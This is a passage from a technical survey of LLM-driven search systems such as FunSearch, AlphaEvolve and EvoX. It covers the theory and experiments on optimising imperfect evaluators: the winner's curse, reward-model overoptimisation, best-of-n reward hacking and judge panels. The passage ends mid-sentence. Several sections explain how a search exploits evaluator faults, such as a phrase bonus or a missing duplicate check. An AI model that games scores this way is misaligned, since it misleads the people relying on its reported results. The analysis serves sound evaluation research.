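4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and scores the result. It discards functions that take too much time or memory, or whose output is invalid.
5. The new function joins the island its two parents came from, and can appear in later prompts.

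The prompt orders the two functions by score but, unlike OPRO's prompts, omits the scores themselves. Showing two functions worked better than showing one, and adding more helped little. FunSearch compensates for the limited feedback by generating many samples. Each of its results took around a million samples from Codey, a fast Google model for code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the choice of model made little difference.

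### Sampling and islands

Drawing the two functions in step 1 takes some care. FunSearch groups the functions on an island into clusters, so that functions with identical scores on every input fall together. It picks cluster i with probability

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / (exp(s_1 / T) + exp(s_2 / T) + …)

where s_i is the cluster's score and T, the *temperature*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. With two clusters that score 400 and 410, the better one has a 73% chance at T = 10 and an 88% chance at T = 5. EvoPrompt's roulette wheel would give it 51%. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills up, then periodically sets it back to its starting value. Within the chosen cluster it favours shorter functions, which tend to be easier to read and less tied to particular cases.

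The islands, like GEPA's Pareto front, help keep the search from getting stuck on one decent candidate. Each island starts with a copy of the user's program and develops separately. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and deletes all programs from the worse half. It then restarts each emptied island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

### What FunSearch found

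In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before, in only four of 140 runs. The low success rate means the search needs more computation, but it doesn't cast doubt on the result, because the check confirms that the set is a cap set. With a prompt optimiser, the best score from 140 runs might be due to luck.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch to raise the lower bound on the *capacity*, which measures how fast cap sets grow with the dimension. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity is the least upper bound of c_n^(1/n) over all n. The set of 512 shows only that the capacity is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. Mathematicians had already proved a lower bound of 2.2180 by combining smaller cap sets into very large ones. FunSearch found a better way to combine them, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

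The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, which made the space far smaller, and reached 2.2202. Most of the improvement came after people read the program and changed the search. The best known upper bound is 2.756, so a large gap remains.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, applies the same cycle to much larger programs. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of mathematicians working with it, list what a user provides: a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the paper that introduced the system, compare it with FunSearch along these lines:

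| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| What the prompt contains | Earlier programs | Earlier programs with scores and outputs, plus background on the problem |
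| Effect of a stronger model | None found | Better results |
| Number of scores | One | One or several |

The user puts markers around the parts of the code that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest acts as the skeleton. The *prompt sampler* draws a parent program from the database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. It can also add equations, papers or instructions from the user, and vary the wording at random so that the generator's proposals differ more.

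Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy, the current one with 86.2%, and an instruction to improve the current one. The generator's reply starts with a rationale for the changes, which is that the network is small and could use more capacity. Each change is a pair of text blocks, the lines to replace followed by the new lines. AlphaEvolve applies these edits to the current program to produce the new one. A fast Gemini model generates most proposals, and a stronger one occasionally provides better ones.

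Scoring a candidate can take up to about 100 hours of computing, so users can arrange the tests as a *cascade* of increasing difficulty. Only candidates that do well enough at one stage go on to the next. As an invented example, suppose an easy test takes a minute and the full test an hour. If 90 of 100 candidates fail the easy test, scoring them all takes 11 hours and 40 minutes instead of more than 100 hours. However, the cascade also drops any program that does badly on easy cases but would have done well on hard ones.

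Some qualities, such as simplicity, are hard to test, so a user can also have an LLM judge grade the programs and include its grades in the score. Scored programs go into a database that combines islands with a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each of many kinds.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts. In this optional step, called *meta prompt evolution*, a language model proposes instructions and context, and AlphaEvolve evolves them alongside the programs in a separate database. These instructions resemble Promptbreeder's mutation prompts. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they switched this step off in a test on matrix multiplication. They also got worse results when they left out the background information, used only a small model, or gave the generator the same initial program every time instead of evolved ones.

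### A result in mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications of single numbers, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49.

The 48-multiplication procedure was found by a search program that the generator wrote. The generator started from a standard program that searches for such procedures by numerical optimisation, and revised it repeatedly. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and scored it higher for finding procedures with fewer multiplications and for finding them more often. The successful version came after 15 rounds of changes, including a new penalty for entries that weren't multiples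 of one half.

That penalty matters because numerical optimisation tends to end with values like 0.4998, and a procedure must be exactly right to count. The evaluator therefore rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number before judging it. A rounded procedure is correct if it satisfies 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, one for each choice of an entry from the first matrix, the second matrix and the product. A computer can check these exactly. Novikov and colleagues published the procedures in a notebook, so anyone can repeat the check.

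The claim is that AlphaEvolve found the first improvement on Strassen's method that works for ordinary real and complex numbers and can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. This is sometimes shortened to "the first improvement on Strassen", which is too broad. An earlier system needed only 47 multiplications, compared with Strassen's 49, for matrices over a number system with just two elements, 0 and 1. Other known methods also use fewer than 49 but can't be applied repeatedly. Across the 54 matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known count for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for two.

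### A result in engineering

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processing power, that power goes to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the machines for each job. Write c for the job's processor needs as a share of what the machine has free, and m for the same share of its memory. The function it found is

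score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the machine with the highest score gets the job. On a machine where the job would take half of each resource, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On one where it would take 20% of the free processor time and 80% of the free memory, the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the function steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and strand the other.

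Such a rule can't be proved good, because its performance depends on which jobs arrive. During the search, the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It did better than the existing rule, and Google introduced it across all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. This is the company's own figure, but three separate checks support it, the last of them on real jobs.

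The design also limited the harm a bad function could do. Borg decides which machines can run a job before the function ranks them, so a bad one could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

### Open versions and EvoX

AlphaEvolve is a commercial product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview on Google Cloud, and the product became generally available in July 2026. Independent developers have built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). OpenEvolve reproduces the basic loop, with islands and an archive of good programs. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open version and reports results at least as good as AlphaEvolve's published ones on five of nine benchmarks. The system also did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with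 the same budget.

All of these systems follow search rules that people set in advance. In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite its rules during the run. They argue that different problems, and different stages of one problem, need different kinds of search. In packing problems, small adjustments to a good arrangement may keep improving it. When the task is to place AI models on graphics processors, adjusting a simple rule such as "use the least busy processor" soon stops helping, and progress requires a different approach.

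EvoX runs two loops. The inner one evolves programs in the usual way under a *search strategy*, which determines which parent to change, which other programs to show the generator, and whether to ask for a small refinement or a new design. The outer loop checks progress after every W candidates. If the best score has risen by less than a set threshold, a language model writes a new strategy, based on how earlier strategies performed and on the current state of the population. The programs found so far stay in the database. EvoX rates each strategy by

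J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W

where s_start and s_end are the best scores before and after the strategy's turn. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting point, where they are usually harder to make. For W = 16, a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 earns 0.055, and a rise from 4.0 to 4.2 earns 0.080.

Liu and colleagues gave each system 100 iterations and report that EvoX beat the open alternatives on most of nearly 200 tasks. On 172 competitive programming problems, its median score was 75.5, against 56.2 for the best of the others. In mathematics the margins were tiny. On one circle-packing problem, EvoX reached 2.636, while AlphaEvolve's published figure is 2.635. These rankings may not be stable, since Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the order of EvoX, OpenEvolve and a third system changed with the number of runs.

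### What running the program can establish

Running a program gives the evaluator stronger evidence than an opinion about the code would. For cap sets and matrix multiplication, that evidence is conclusive because the program's output either meets the definition or doesn't. People can check the result without trusting the generator or understanding how the program works.

In most practical uses, the evaluator can test a program only on a sample of inputs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, where each item has to go into a bin as soon as it arrives. On the largest problems in a standard collection, FunSearch's rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for the common "best fit" rule. The search had trained on smaller, separately generated problems, so this is good evidence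 that the rule carries over to new ones, but it still comes from a sample. Testing a sample also can't show that a program gives correct output on every possible input. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a core computation in language models, by 32%, using an evaluator that compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

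Even an exact check covers only the requirements that someone wrote into it. A cap-set evaluator might look for three different vectors that add up to zero, then return the length of the list without checking for repeats. A program could then score 512 by listing the 256 vectors of 0s and 1s twice. FunSearch's skeleton prevents this because the evolved function only sets the order in which the skeleton considers vectors. If the search can rewrite the code that builds the list, the evaluator has to catch the duplicates. Oved and colleagues describe a similar omission in practice, in a benchmark for scheduling database transactions whose validity check doesn't test whether the schedule includes all of them.

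## Theory of why optimising an imperfect score can mislead

If an evaluator does not check for duplicate vectors, that fault is easy to describe exactly. Most evaluators have vaguer faults, and theory helps to work out how those faults will affect a search. Theory shows what can happen under stated assumptions, but measurement is needed to find out how often real loops meet them.

Wahi separates two averages. Let R(x, y) be the true worth of answer y to input x, and R̂(x, y) the score that the evaluator gives it. For a prompt p, the *expected true reward* J(p) is the average of R over all the inputs the prompt will meet and all the answers the generator may give. The *expected score* Ĵ(p) is the same average of R̂. The *gap* is

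g(p) = Ĵ(p) − J(p)

A prompt with a true average of 70 points and an expected score of 80 has a gap of 10 points. The gap only makes sense if both numbers are on the same scale. The true average, J, is an idealisation because nobody can observe the true worth of every answer. People instead estimate it with a second evaluator, such as independent tests or an expert.

A loop doesn't observe Ĵ either. It has the measured score S(p), an average over a limited set of examples, which can differ from J for two reasons:

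S(p) − J(p) = [S(p) − Ĵ(p)] + [Ĵ(p) − J(p)]

The first bracket reflects luck in the choice of examples, and it shrinks as the loop uses more of them. The second is the evaluator's own error, which stays the same however many examples the loop uses.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a loop writes 50 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator that makes no mistakes scores each prompt on 50 cases. The measured accuracies then vary around 70% with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so it should be about 85%. With 1,000 cases per prompt, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points and the highest score should be about 73%. In both cases, the expected accuracy of the top-scoring prompt on new cases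 is still 70%.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that the curse arises whenever researchers compare several options on the same labelled data, including when they design questionnaires.

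Choosing the top score is still sensible when the prompts really differ. If true accuracies have variance V, the noise has variance W, and both are normal and independent, a prompt that scores t points above the average has an expected true advantage of t × V / (V + W). Noise of this kind therefore exaggerates the expected gain but does not reverse it. For example, if true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, a prompt that scores 10 points above the average has an expected true advantage of about 1.8 points when tested on 50 cases and about 8 points when tested on 1,000.

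The 85% in the example assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, which is rarely true in a loop because the loop tests every prompt on the same cases. Suppose that every prompt gets the same 30 cases right and the same 10 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the remaining 10 right. The true accuracy is still 70%, but the prompts can now differ on only 10 cases, and the best of 50 should score about 77%. If the 50 cases happen to be easy, every prompt's score rises together, which makes the reported accuracy too high without affecting which prompt wins.

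Rewrites of a single instruction tend to give similar answers. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and found that the new candidates resembled one another more than they resembled the prompt they came from. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers are also similar to one another, which lets researchers reuse a test set for longer before its results become unreliable.

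Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for how large a gain luck alone could produce. If a loop tries k candidates that are no better than the starting prompt, on n examples, the best of them should appear to gain about

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a candidate's score and the starting prompt's. The formula runs high when k is small. For four candidates, as Hu and Tang note, the last factor should be 1.03 and the formula gives 1.67. Giummarra and colleagues also simulated the lucky gains directly. In one GEPA run, which tested nine prompts on 100 HotpotQA questions, the formula gave 3.8 points and the simulation typically gave 2.6. GEPA's actual validation gain was 1.3 points, and on held-out questions the new prompt did slightly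 worse than the old one. A run on maths problems with only three candidates gained 6.0 points, more than 95% of the simulated lucky gains, and most of that gain carried over to new problems. These are single runs, and Giummarra and colleagues treat the formula as a warning light, with no claim that it marks a safe threshold.

### Reusing one validation set

A loop makes this choice repeatedly, and most of the rewrites it chooses from may be bad. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current prompt.

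Suppose a rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the current prompt, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. A rule that keeps any rewrite with a higher score will accept this one about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain will average 2.6 points. If the loop draws fresh examples every round and all its proposals are slightly harmful, accuracy can gradually fall even though every accepted change scored higher than the prompt it replaced.

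Most loops reuse the same examples in every round. A prompt that won partly by luck therefore keeps its inflated score, and new candidates must beat that score on the same cases. This stops some harmful rewrites but may also stop real improvements, an effect that Hu and Tang call *lock-in*, though they did not isolate it from other causes. Each round also gives the optimiser another chance to fit those particular cases. After 11 to 20 rounds, the amount by which the current prompt's score exceeded its held-out accuracy had grown by about 14 points with 16 validation cases, 7 with 64, and 2 with 256.

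One possible remedy is to demand a larger gain before accepting a change. With a fresh set of examples and independent noise, the threshold that maximises the expected improvement in one round is

−μ × e² / s²

where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s the spread of those effects and e the standard deviation of the noise. If the average proposal loses 2 points, with s = 4 and e = 6, a change should show a gain of at least 4.5 points. Accepting every positive gain is best only when the average proposal does neither good nor harm. In practice, however, none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried beat the simple one over whole runs. The formula assumes known values for μ and s and looks only one round ahead, and a reused validation set breaks its assumption of fresh examples.

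Reporting the gain correctly is easier than choosing a better prompt. Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts on 64 cases that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure that repeatedly splits the examples into one part for choosing and one for measuring. In the paper's tests, the average error stayed below a tenth of a percentage point.

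### Errors that favour particular answers

Suppose now that the sample is large enough for luck not to matter, but the evaluator is biased. An LLM judge marks answers out of 100 and adds 10 points to any answer that contains a certain phrase. The optimiser proposes two edits to the current prompt. Edit A makes the generator use the phrase and changes nothing else. Edit B improves the quality of the answers by 3 points.

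| Prompt | True reward J | Expected score Ĵ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| With edit A | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| With edit B | 73 | 73 | 0 |

The loop keeps A. It would also keep A if the phrase displaced something useful and lowered the true reward by 5 points to 65, because A would score 75. The compliance loop whose judge favoured certain keywords seems to have worked in much the same way.

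More data makes this mistake more likely. Suppose that with 50 cases the measured difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 10 points. A's expected lead is 7 points, so B, the better edit, wins by chance about one time in four. With 1,000 cases the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points, and B wins about one time in a thousand. Larger validation sets are the standard remedy for the winner's curse, but here they make the better edit less likely to be chosen.

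A later round may still add B on top of A and reach 83. The bonus does the most harm when only some edits can be kept, for instance because the prompt must be short or the pool of candidates has one place left.

An evaluator can be badly wrong without misleading the loop. If the judge adds 10 points to every answer, then Ĵ(p) = J(p) + 10 for every prompt. The current prompt scores 80 and edit B scores 83, so the loop correctly chooses B. Wahi uses this case to show that a large gap between Ĵ and J isn't evidence of reward hacking on its own. The error affects the loop's choice only if it differs between the answers being compared. A constant error does distort the reported level, so it would mislead someone who had decided to release any prompt that scored above 80. The error also stops being constant near the top of the scale, because a judge that can't score above 100 can't add the full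 10 points to a true score above 90.

### Overoptimising a reward model

The classic measurements of this effect come from work on training chatbots. A *reward model* is a language model trained to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how real quality changes as optimisation pushes such a score higher.

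*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The study used those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against them. It did this with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gold model then scored the results.

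At first the gold score rose along with the small model's score. Then it peaked and fell, while the small model's score went on rising. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = α / 2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then checked it on values up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training labels both gave better gold scores. Making the generator larger, in a comparison of only two sizes, hardly changed how much overoptimisation occurred.

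Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. The independent noise that produces the winner's curse can't explain the fall, because when that noise is normally distributed, the true reward keeps rising with the score, only more slowly.

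A small example by Wahi makes the shape easy to follow. A generator has five possible answers, and the evaluator overrates the two rarest:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The effect of best-of-n follows directly from these numbers:

| n | Expected score | Expected true reward |
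|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight samples, the choice is usually among a, b and c, which the evaluator ranks correctly. With a hundred, d or e appears 98% of the time and is chosen. A spot check of ordinary answers would have found little wrong with this evaluator, because it overrates only one in 25 of them.

Gao and colleagues used now-dated models of the GPT-3 generation, which they considered too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, so they advised caution in extrapolating their results. Their gold model was itself only a stand-in for people. They also optimised by changing weights or picking among answers rather than rewriting prompts, so their results support the general mechanism but give no numbers for prompt loops.

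In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, the true reward in best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. It may therefore rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K did rise and then fall.

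If there is a peak, the aim is to stop there. Khalaf and colleagues do this by tuning n, or by softening the choice so that the top score doesn't always win. The soft version samples the winner with the same formula FunSearch uses to sample its clusters. But finding the right setting requires an independent measure of true quality, which an unsupervised loop lacks. In tests on robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that soft selection helped only modestly and that no single setting was best for every type of scoring error.

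Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much a better-informed evaluator helps. In their theory, the largest achievable true gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted distance from the original model. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't raise that maximum, and more data raises it very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, increases √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Their measurements fitted this curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well.

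### Distance from the starting behaviour

Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has moved a model with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If an answer y has probability π₀(y) before optimisation and π(y) after it, KL is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the answers the optimised model gives. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

Best-of-n can move a model only so far. An answer has to appear among the n samples before it can win, and n tries can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was. KL therefore can't exceed log n, and a closer calculation lowers the limit to

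log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100, using natural logarithms, that is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62. Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, had treated this expression as the exact distance. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that it is an upper bound and that the real distance can be much smaller. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain. The distance then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

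A limit on a prompt's length makes the number of possible prompts finite, but it doesn't give a similar guarantee that the generator will stay close to its starting behaviour. Suppose the generator opens an answer with a particular sentence once in a million times. A short instruction to begin with that sentence could make it do so every time, and the KL would then be at least log 1,000,000, or 13.8. The best-of-n bound doesn't reach that figure until n is about 2.7 million. Conversely, adding three pages of advice that the generator already follows could change almost nothing.

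Length limits are still useful in practice because a short prompt has less room for copied answers and takes less time to review. Wahi warns that even if each round's edits are limited, many small edits can add up to a large change. The best-of-n guarantee also weakens when a loop rewrites the prompt and then picks the best of 100 answers, because the 3.62 limits only the distance from the new prompt's behaviour, not from the old prompt's.

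Even a real limit on KL buys only modest protection. If the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width M, Wahi shows that optimisation can change the gap by at most

M × √(KL / 2)

For the judge with the 10-point bonus, M is 10. Best-of-2 has a KL of at most 0.19, so it can widen the gap by no more than 3.1 points. For best-of-100 the formula gives a limit of 13.4 points, which is useless because a 10-point bonus can't widen the gap by more than 10.

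A method that moves a model less can carry more risk than one that moves it further. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely answers, all worthless, in which the evaluator wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One method can shift the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, a KL of 0.280. This moves the model away from the overrated answer, so the gap between the score and the true value never exceeds the one-third it started at. Another method can shift the probabilities only to 33%, 40% and 27%, a KL of 0.013, but this moves the model towards the overrated answer and widens the gap to 0.40.

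The effect of optimisation depends on which answer the evaluator overrates, as the five-answer generator shows. Wahi also gives it a second evaluator, which overrates answer a, the worthless answer that already makes up half of all output. Best-of-2 lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18, with no initial improvement. The restricted range of Wahi's simplified model of prompting kept the true reward at 0.60 under the first evaluator but lowered it to 0.04 under the second. One method's worst case is certain to be at least as bad as another's only if it can produce every behaviour the other can, and even then its search may never find that worst case.

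### Several evaluators instead of one

If one judge has a weakness for a phrase, averaging the scores of several judges should dilute it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out when it does. Suppose m judges make errors of equal variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of any two judges is ρ. The variance of the averaged score's error is then

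σ² × (1/m + ρ × (m − 1)/m)

Averaging five uncorrelated judges gives a fifth of a single judge's variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives three fifths, equivalent to fewer than two independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps at that correlation, since even a thousand would be equivalent to no more than two independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about one and a half independent judges.

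They then turn from the average answer to the one that a search selects. If the averaged error has variance v and its extremes are no more common than under a normal distribution, the best of K candidates overstates its quality by an expected √(2v × log K) at most, apart from any constant offset. For judges whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a search over 100 candidates, the limits are as follows:

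| Panel | Variance v | Largest expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 100 | 30 points |
| Five judges, correlation 0.5 | 60 | 24 points |
| Five judges, correlation 0 | 20 | 14 points |

These are upper bounds, and the actual overstatement may be far lower. The bounds grow slowly with K, so a panel's correlation can matter more than a moderate increase in search size.

Disagreement among the judges is a poor guide to the remaining error, because a mistake they all share produces no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal a shared mistake. Any set of scores would stay the same if the true quality of some answers were 10 points higher and every judge's error on those answers were 10 points lower. Five judges that all add 10 undeserved points for a phrase therefore give the same scores as five accurate judges of an answer that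 is 10 points better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an exact test, or further assumptions about the judges.

Afrin and Shihab also tested real panels of judges on 120 school maths problems, picking the best of 32 answers to each. Panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 5.8 points. None of the more complex ways of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average. They also tried to certify a limit on the error from real data, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

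In a prompt loop, where the search learns from earlier scores, the theorem holds only if the judges' errors also remain as well behaved on new candidates as on old ones. An optimiser that has learned what the panel scores highly tends to propose more of it, which is how this condition would fail.

### A fixed evaluator and one under revision

Most of these results assume that the evaluator stays the same while the loop runs. Wahi distinguishes this case from *co-adaptation*, in which people or another program also revise the evaluator in response to what the search finds. With a fixed evaluator, scores are comparable across rounds, but any fault remains, and each round gives the search another chance to come across it.

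Correcting the judge can remove the fault. Without the judge's 10-point bonus, the prompt with edit A falls from 80 to 70, and the prompt with edit B wins at 73. This works only if the loop has kept B and scores both prompts again, rather than comparing A's old 80 with scores from the corrected judge.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much regularly retraining the reward model would help in reinforcement learning. If the model being trained covers the same distance d in k stages, with people retraining the reward model between stages, the final gold score should rise by β × d × log k. The calculation assumes that each stage behaves like the first and that people supply fresh judgements as the model changes. In this calculation, retraining does not reduce the loss due to ordinary noise.

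Automatically tuning a judge to agree with reference labels on ordinary answers helps less. Wahi points out that such a judge can agree with the labels more often and still keep a small class of exploitable mistakes. In the five-answer example, correcting the score of answer e would barely change the judge's overall agreement, because answer e makes up only 0.5% of ordinary output, but it makes up 39% of answers chosen as the best of 100.

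## Controlled comparisons of what causes the reported gains

A prompt loop's score can rise even if the evaluator's feedback contributes nothing. A language model asked to improve a prompt may add sensible advice without any test results. A loop that tries 50 prompts and keeps the best will usually beat its starting prompt, even if the model writing them gets no information about what was wrong with the others. To find out what feedback adds, researchers remove or corrupt one part of a loop, keep the rest the same, and compare the results.

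The main control is *generate-and-select*. A writing model proposes prompts without information about how earlier ones scored, the evaluator scores them, and the loop keeps the best. APE works this way by default. If a more elaborate optimiser can't beat this control with the same compute, its added complexity isn't justified on that task.

Controlled experiments are better evidence of cause than comparisons of published scores because they keep the models and tasks the same. Their results may not carry over to other models or tasks, and a small experiment may fail to detect a real difference.

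### Training on wrong answers

ProTeGi and TextGrad treat written criticism of a prompt as a kind of gradient. If the analogy holds, criticism based on wrong answers should make the prompt worse. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets: expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), logic puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies), and arithmetic with made-up operators (Multistep Arithmetic).

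Each run used 30 training questions in batches of three. In some runs, the evaluator compared the generator's answers with deliberately wrong ones, which for the science questions were the options listed after the correct ones. In *unvalidated* runs, the loop wrote a new prompt after each batch and switched to it immediately. In *validated* runs, the loop wrote three candidates after each batch, tested them on 50 other questions, and switched only if the best one beat the current prompt. Melcer and colleagues did 30 unvalidated and five validated runs of each configuration.

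Wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the 12 main comparisons. The smallest p-value (the chance of seeing such a large drop if the wrong answers did no harm) was 0.20, above the significance threshold of 0.0125.

The unvalidated comparisons used 30 runs per configuration, which gave a test a 79% chance of detecting a large loss (0.8 standard deviations). They are fairly good evidence against a large loss but could easily have missed a small one. The validated comparisons used only five runs, which reduced the chance to 12%, so they are close to uninformative. More validated runs would have been expensive, since the experiments already cost about $42,500 in model calls.

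Melcer and colleagues think that the loops mostly add format rules and general advice, such as reasoning step by step, not giving up with "unknown", or keeping answers within the length limit. A writing model can often infer such advice from the generator's outputs without knowing the right answers. This explanation only partly fits the runs in which the evaluator supplied no answers. Accuracy did not drop significantly on the science and arithmetic questions, but it did in the unvalidated runs on Web of Lies, where the generator answers "unknown" too often. A random wrong answer to those puzzles usually contains a definite yes or no, so the writing model may still have inferred from it that "unknown" was a mistake.

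One of the best Web of Lies prompts improved because of a false rule. In that run, an LLM judge replaced the answer key, and its feedback included the false claim that a puzzle had definite answers, when one character's honesty could not be determined. The optimiser then wrote a rule that these puzzles always have definite answers. Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately and found that the section with this rule produced the gain. Most of the puzzles do have definite answers, so the rule raised accuracy, although it misleads the generator on the rest.

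The training examples still helped, even if correct answers mattered little. Accuracy rose on the science and arithmetic questions when the writing model saw only the current prompt and an instruction to improve it. Criticism based on examples did better than that instruction alone on Multistep Arithmetic, and also on Web of Lies in the unvalidated runs. Correct answers may matter more for choosing prompts than for writing them. In an exploratory test, wrong answers in both the validation and training sets lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic, though the result was barely significant and came from five runs.

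To find out why validation sometimes helps, Melcer and colleagues returned to a Web of Lies configuration in which it had helped a great deal. They did 40 new runs without validation, plus 15 validated runs for each number of candidates per batch from one to five. Validation did not significantly improve results with one candidate, but it did with five (p = 0.0014). The benefit seems to come mostly from having more prompts to choose from, and less from rejecting bad rewrites.

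### Generate-and-select against GEPA

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) used generate-and-select to measure what more complex optimisers add. In each round, the writing model receives a few random training examples and writes a prompt. The loop scores the prompt on a fixed validation set and keeps it if it beats the best so far. The writing model never receives scores, criticism or earlier prompts.

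Chen ran this control and GEPA on GEPA's six original tasks. The results with GPT-4.1 Mini were as follows:

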